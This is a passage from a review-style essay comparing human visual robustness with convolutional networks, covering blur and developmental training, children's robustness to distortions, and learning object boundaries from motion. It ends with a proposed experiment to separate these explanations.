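In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) trained eight CNN architectures on sharp pictures, on a mixture with weak blur, and on a mixture with strong blur. The weak mixture, based on eye-tracking data from everyday tasks such as making a sandwich, had 69 per cent sharp pictures and few very blurred ones. The strong mixture used five levels equally often, from sharp to very blurred, to imitate the decline in resolution away from the centre of gaze.

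Weak blur increased shape bias slightly. With strong blur, the networks classified images by shape rather than texture more than 60 per cent of the time. Blur training also improved accuracy on 14 of 19 kinds of image damage, including several kinds of pixel noise that were absent from training. It did not reliably improve accuracy on images with fog, snow or reduced contrast. It raised accuracy under one adversarial attack from 4.5 to 12.0 per cent, which is still very low. A network with recurrent connections gained no more from strong blur than a feedforward network of comparable depth, so this benefit, at least, doesn't depend on feedback.

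Newborns see very little detail, but the blur that people go on seeing throughout life could matter more than the blur of their first months. The evidence is that a network can quickly forget what it learned from blurred pictures. Avberšek, Zeman and Op de Beeck (2021), in *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency*, trained a CNN on very blurred pictures and then on progressively sharper ones. Its accuracy on the blurriest pictures fell to zero as soon as sharper ones replaced them. When the researchers kept some of the blurred pictures in each later stage, accuracy on the blurriest reached 32 per cent, but accuracy on ordinary pictures was 51 per cent, compared with 60 per cent after ordinary training.

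Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, found that gradually changing a network's training pictures had lasting effects, though blur was not the main cause. They used measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 to make the pictures gradually gain sharpness, colour and contrast. To imitate poor contrast sensitivity, they split each picture into its spatial frequencies and deleted those too faint for someone of the simulated age to see. This removed faint texture but kept strong, coarse structure.

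In Lu and colleagues' tests, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34, and the full sequence raised it to 0.85. Contrast development alone gave 0.73, but sharpness development alone gave only 0.41. Contrast sensitivity matures more slowly than sharpness, which may be why the network kept the effects of its early training. Shuffling the same levels of sharpness, colour and contrast in time gave a lower shape bias than presenting them in developmental order.

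One of their tests, which concerns backgrounds more directly, uses pictures in which scene elements, such as trees or buildings, form the shape of something else. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in 8.7 per cent of them, while the version with the strongest developmental training identified it in 36.2 per cent. That version classified the picture as the scene in only 20 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent for other networks. So changing the training pictures alone can make a network rely much less on the scene, with no segmentation step.

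These figures partly reflect choices that Lu and colleagues made. No measurement of infants establishes how faint a frequency must be before a network should lose it, so the team tried many settings and selected some with shape bias in mind. They describe the sequence as an approximation of infant vision. Neither they nor Jang and Tong ran the harder test of giving their networks a new spurious feature to learn. In *Feature blindness*, a network already trained to prefer shape stopped relying on it when another feature predicted the category better, but people mostly didn't. Unless developmental training produces a preference that survives this kind of retraining, it is a better explanation of what people rely on at first than of why they keep relying on it.

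### Children and the amount of data

The amount of visual experience may matter more than the kind. Networks trained on ImageNet learn from about 1.3 million pictures, while most networks that match people on distorted pictures learned from far more, between 14 million and 3.6 billion. If people are robust simply because they have seen so much, young children should be much less robust than adults.

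Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested this with 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. The children saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and pointed to one of 16 category icons. Some pictures had up to 35 per cent of their pixels turned black or white. Others had displaced and smeared contours, and a third set came from the cue-conflict test.

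Even the 4- to 6-year-olds coped better with the distortions than networks trained on ImageNet. The children also relied mostly on shape. Huber and colleagues estimated how many images children of each age had seen, and concluded that children need relatively little data compared with the networks that match human robustness.

The comparison somewhat favours people, because the researchers used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments. The estimate also depends on whether the many views a child gets from turning a cup over for a minute count as one image or many. Still, the result makes it unlikely that people are robust simply because they have seen more images. It doesn't count against explanations based on blur, low contrast or moving objects, since a four-year-old has had years of blur and low contrast and plenty of time to learn from objects in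 motion.

### Learning from moving objects

Nothing in a photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder indicates to a network whether the label refers to the bird or the feeder. A child watching the scene sees the bird's parts move together and its outline cover and uncover the background. After the bird flies away, the child still sees the feeder, but nothing that people call a hummingbird.

Infants use this kind of information early. Kellman and Spelke (1983) showed four-month-olds a rod moving back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. The infants later looked longer at two separate pieces than at a whole rod, which suggests that the pieces surprised them. When the rod had not moved, they had no such preference. Elizabeth Spelke and others have argued from experiments like this that infants expect objects to be cohesive and bounded, meaning that an object's parts stay connected as it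 moves and the object stays distinct from its neighbours. These expectations concern objects in general, so infants can apply them before they know any categories.

Motion also seems to help adults who gain sight late. According to the review *Motion perception*, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2009) found that people who had gained sight after many years of probable blindness from birth could tell the direction of motion and use it to divide a scene into objects. The review adds that the researchers had no firm evidence that these people had been completely blind from birth, so some early vision may have contributed.

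A man known as MM, who went blind at three and regained some sight in his forties, could also separate textured regions by their motion. Yet *Plasticity of the Dorsal “Spatial” Stream in Visually Deprived Individuals* reports that he recognised colours and simple shapes but had great difficulty with faces and everyday objects. Being able to pick out moving objects evidently wasn't enough for him to learn to recognise them. But his sight was also poor in other ways, so it is hard to say why he had this difficulty.

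Watching things move during childhood may not be the only way to learn where objects end. Reich and Amedi (2015), in *'Visual’ parsing can be taught quickly without visual experience during critical periods*, trained adults who had been blind from birth to use a device that turns images into sounds. After about 70 hours of training, they could tell objects apart in both two and three dimensions. These adults had handled objects all their lives, and touch may have taught them much of what they needed.

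Segmentation could therefore explain some human robustness without coming before each later act of recognition. Suppose a child learns about cups as follows:

1. Someone slides a cup across a table. Its parts move together, which separates the cup from the table.
2. The child links the word "cup" to features that stay with the moving region, such as the handle. Features of the table get a weaker link or none.
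3. The same thing happens with other cups in other places, and the links to their surroundings weaken further.
4. Years later, the child glimpses a photograph of a cup. The handle and body activate "cup" directly, and the tablecloth has little effect because the child never learned to rely on it.

The last step does not require the child to separate the cup from the tablecloth first. Training on objects with random backgrounds had a similar effect on Xiao and colleagues' networks.

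Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, come closest to testing this in networks. They trained networks without category labels on videos that circle an object, and taught them to represent neighbouring frames similarly. As training progressed, the frames changed gradually from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp. The networks recognised objects in damaged pictures better than networks trained in the standard way, and each of the three ingredients helped by itself. But the sampled views were about 36 degrees apart, so the networks learned to link different views of an object without being trained on continuous motion. The surroundings may also have changed too little for the networks to learn to ignore them.

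Like a mask, motion gives a learner no reason to ignore graffiti on a freight car or a red bar on an invented object, because these features move with the object. Motion does give some protection against a stray pixel, because light and viewpoint change from moment to moment and few accidental details persist. A bigger problem is the lack of evidence. Infants and people with restored sight use motion to find objects, but none of these experiments tested whether this later makes them less dependent on backgrounds.

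### Separating the explanations

An experiment with adults could vary how people learn about objects separately from how easily they can segment them later. People would learn categories of invented objects on patterned backgrounds, where a clearly visible background patch also predicts the category. One group would see short videos in which the object moves and the patch stays still. The other would see the same frames in random order, with pauses, which keeps the views but removes the motion. Training would continue until both groups recognised the objects equally well without the patch.

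The test would use brief still pictures in which the patch indicates a wrong category. In half of them the object would stand out from the background, and in the other half it would blend in. People reasonably rely more on context when an object is hard to see, so the researchers would have to adjust the exposure times until both kinds of picture were equally recognisable without the patch. The explanations then predict different errors:

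| Explanation | When the patch should mislead people more |
|---|---|
| Segmentation at the moment of viewing | when the object blends in, in both groups |
| Learning from motion | after learning from shuffled frames, on both kinds of picture |
| Early filtering | when the patch is coarse enough to pass the filters, whatever the training or test |
| Experience of blur and low contrast | when the patch is coarse and has strong contrast, whatever the training or test |

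More than one of these effects could appear. If the patch misled people mostly when the object blended in, that would be the first direct evidence that segmentation at the moment of viewing helps make people robust. If only the training mattered, segmentation would still be part of the explanation, but through its effect on what people learn.

This experiment can't separate the last two rows, because every ordinary adult has both the filters and the experience. Researchers could separate them in networks by adding fixed Gabor filters, developmental training or both, and then retraining each network with the same spurious features. Studying people who gain sight late could also help. If innate filters protect people, this group should ignore fine patterns from the start, even without a normal visual childhood. The test would need patterns they can see, however, and their sight often remains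 too poor for very fine detail.
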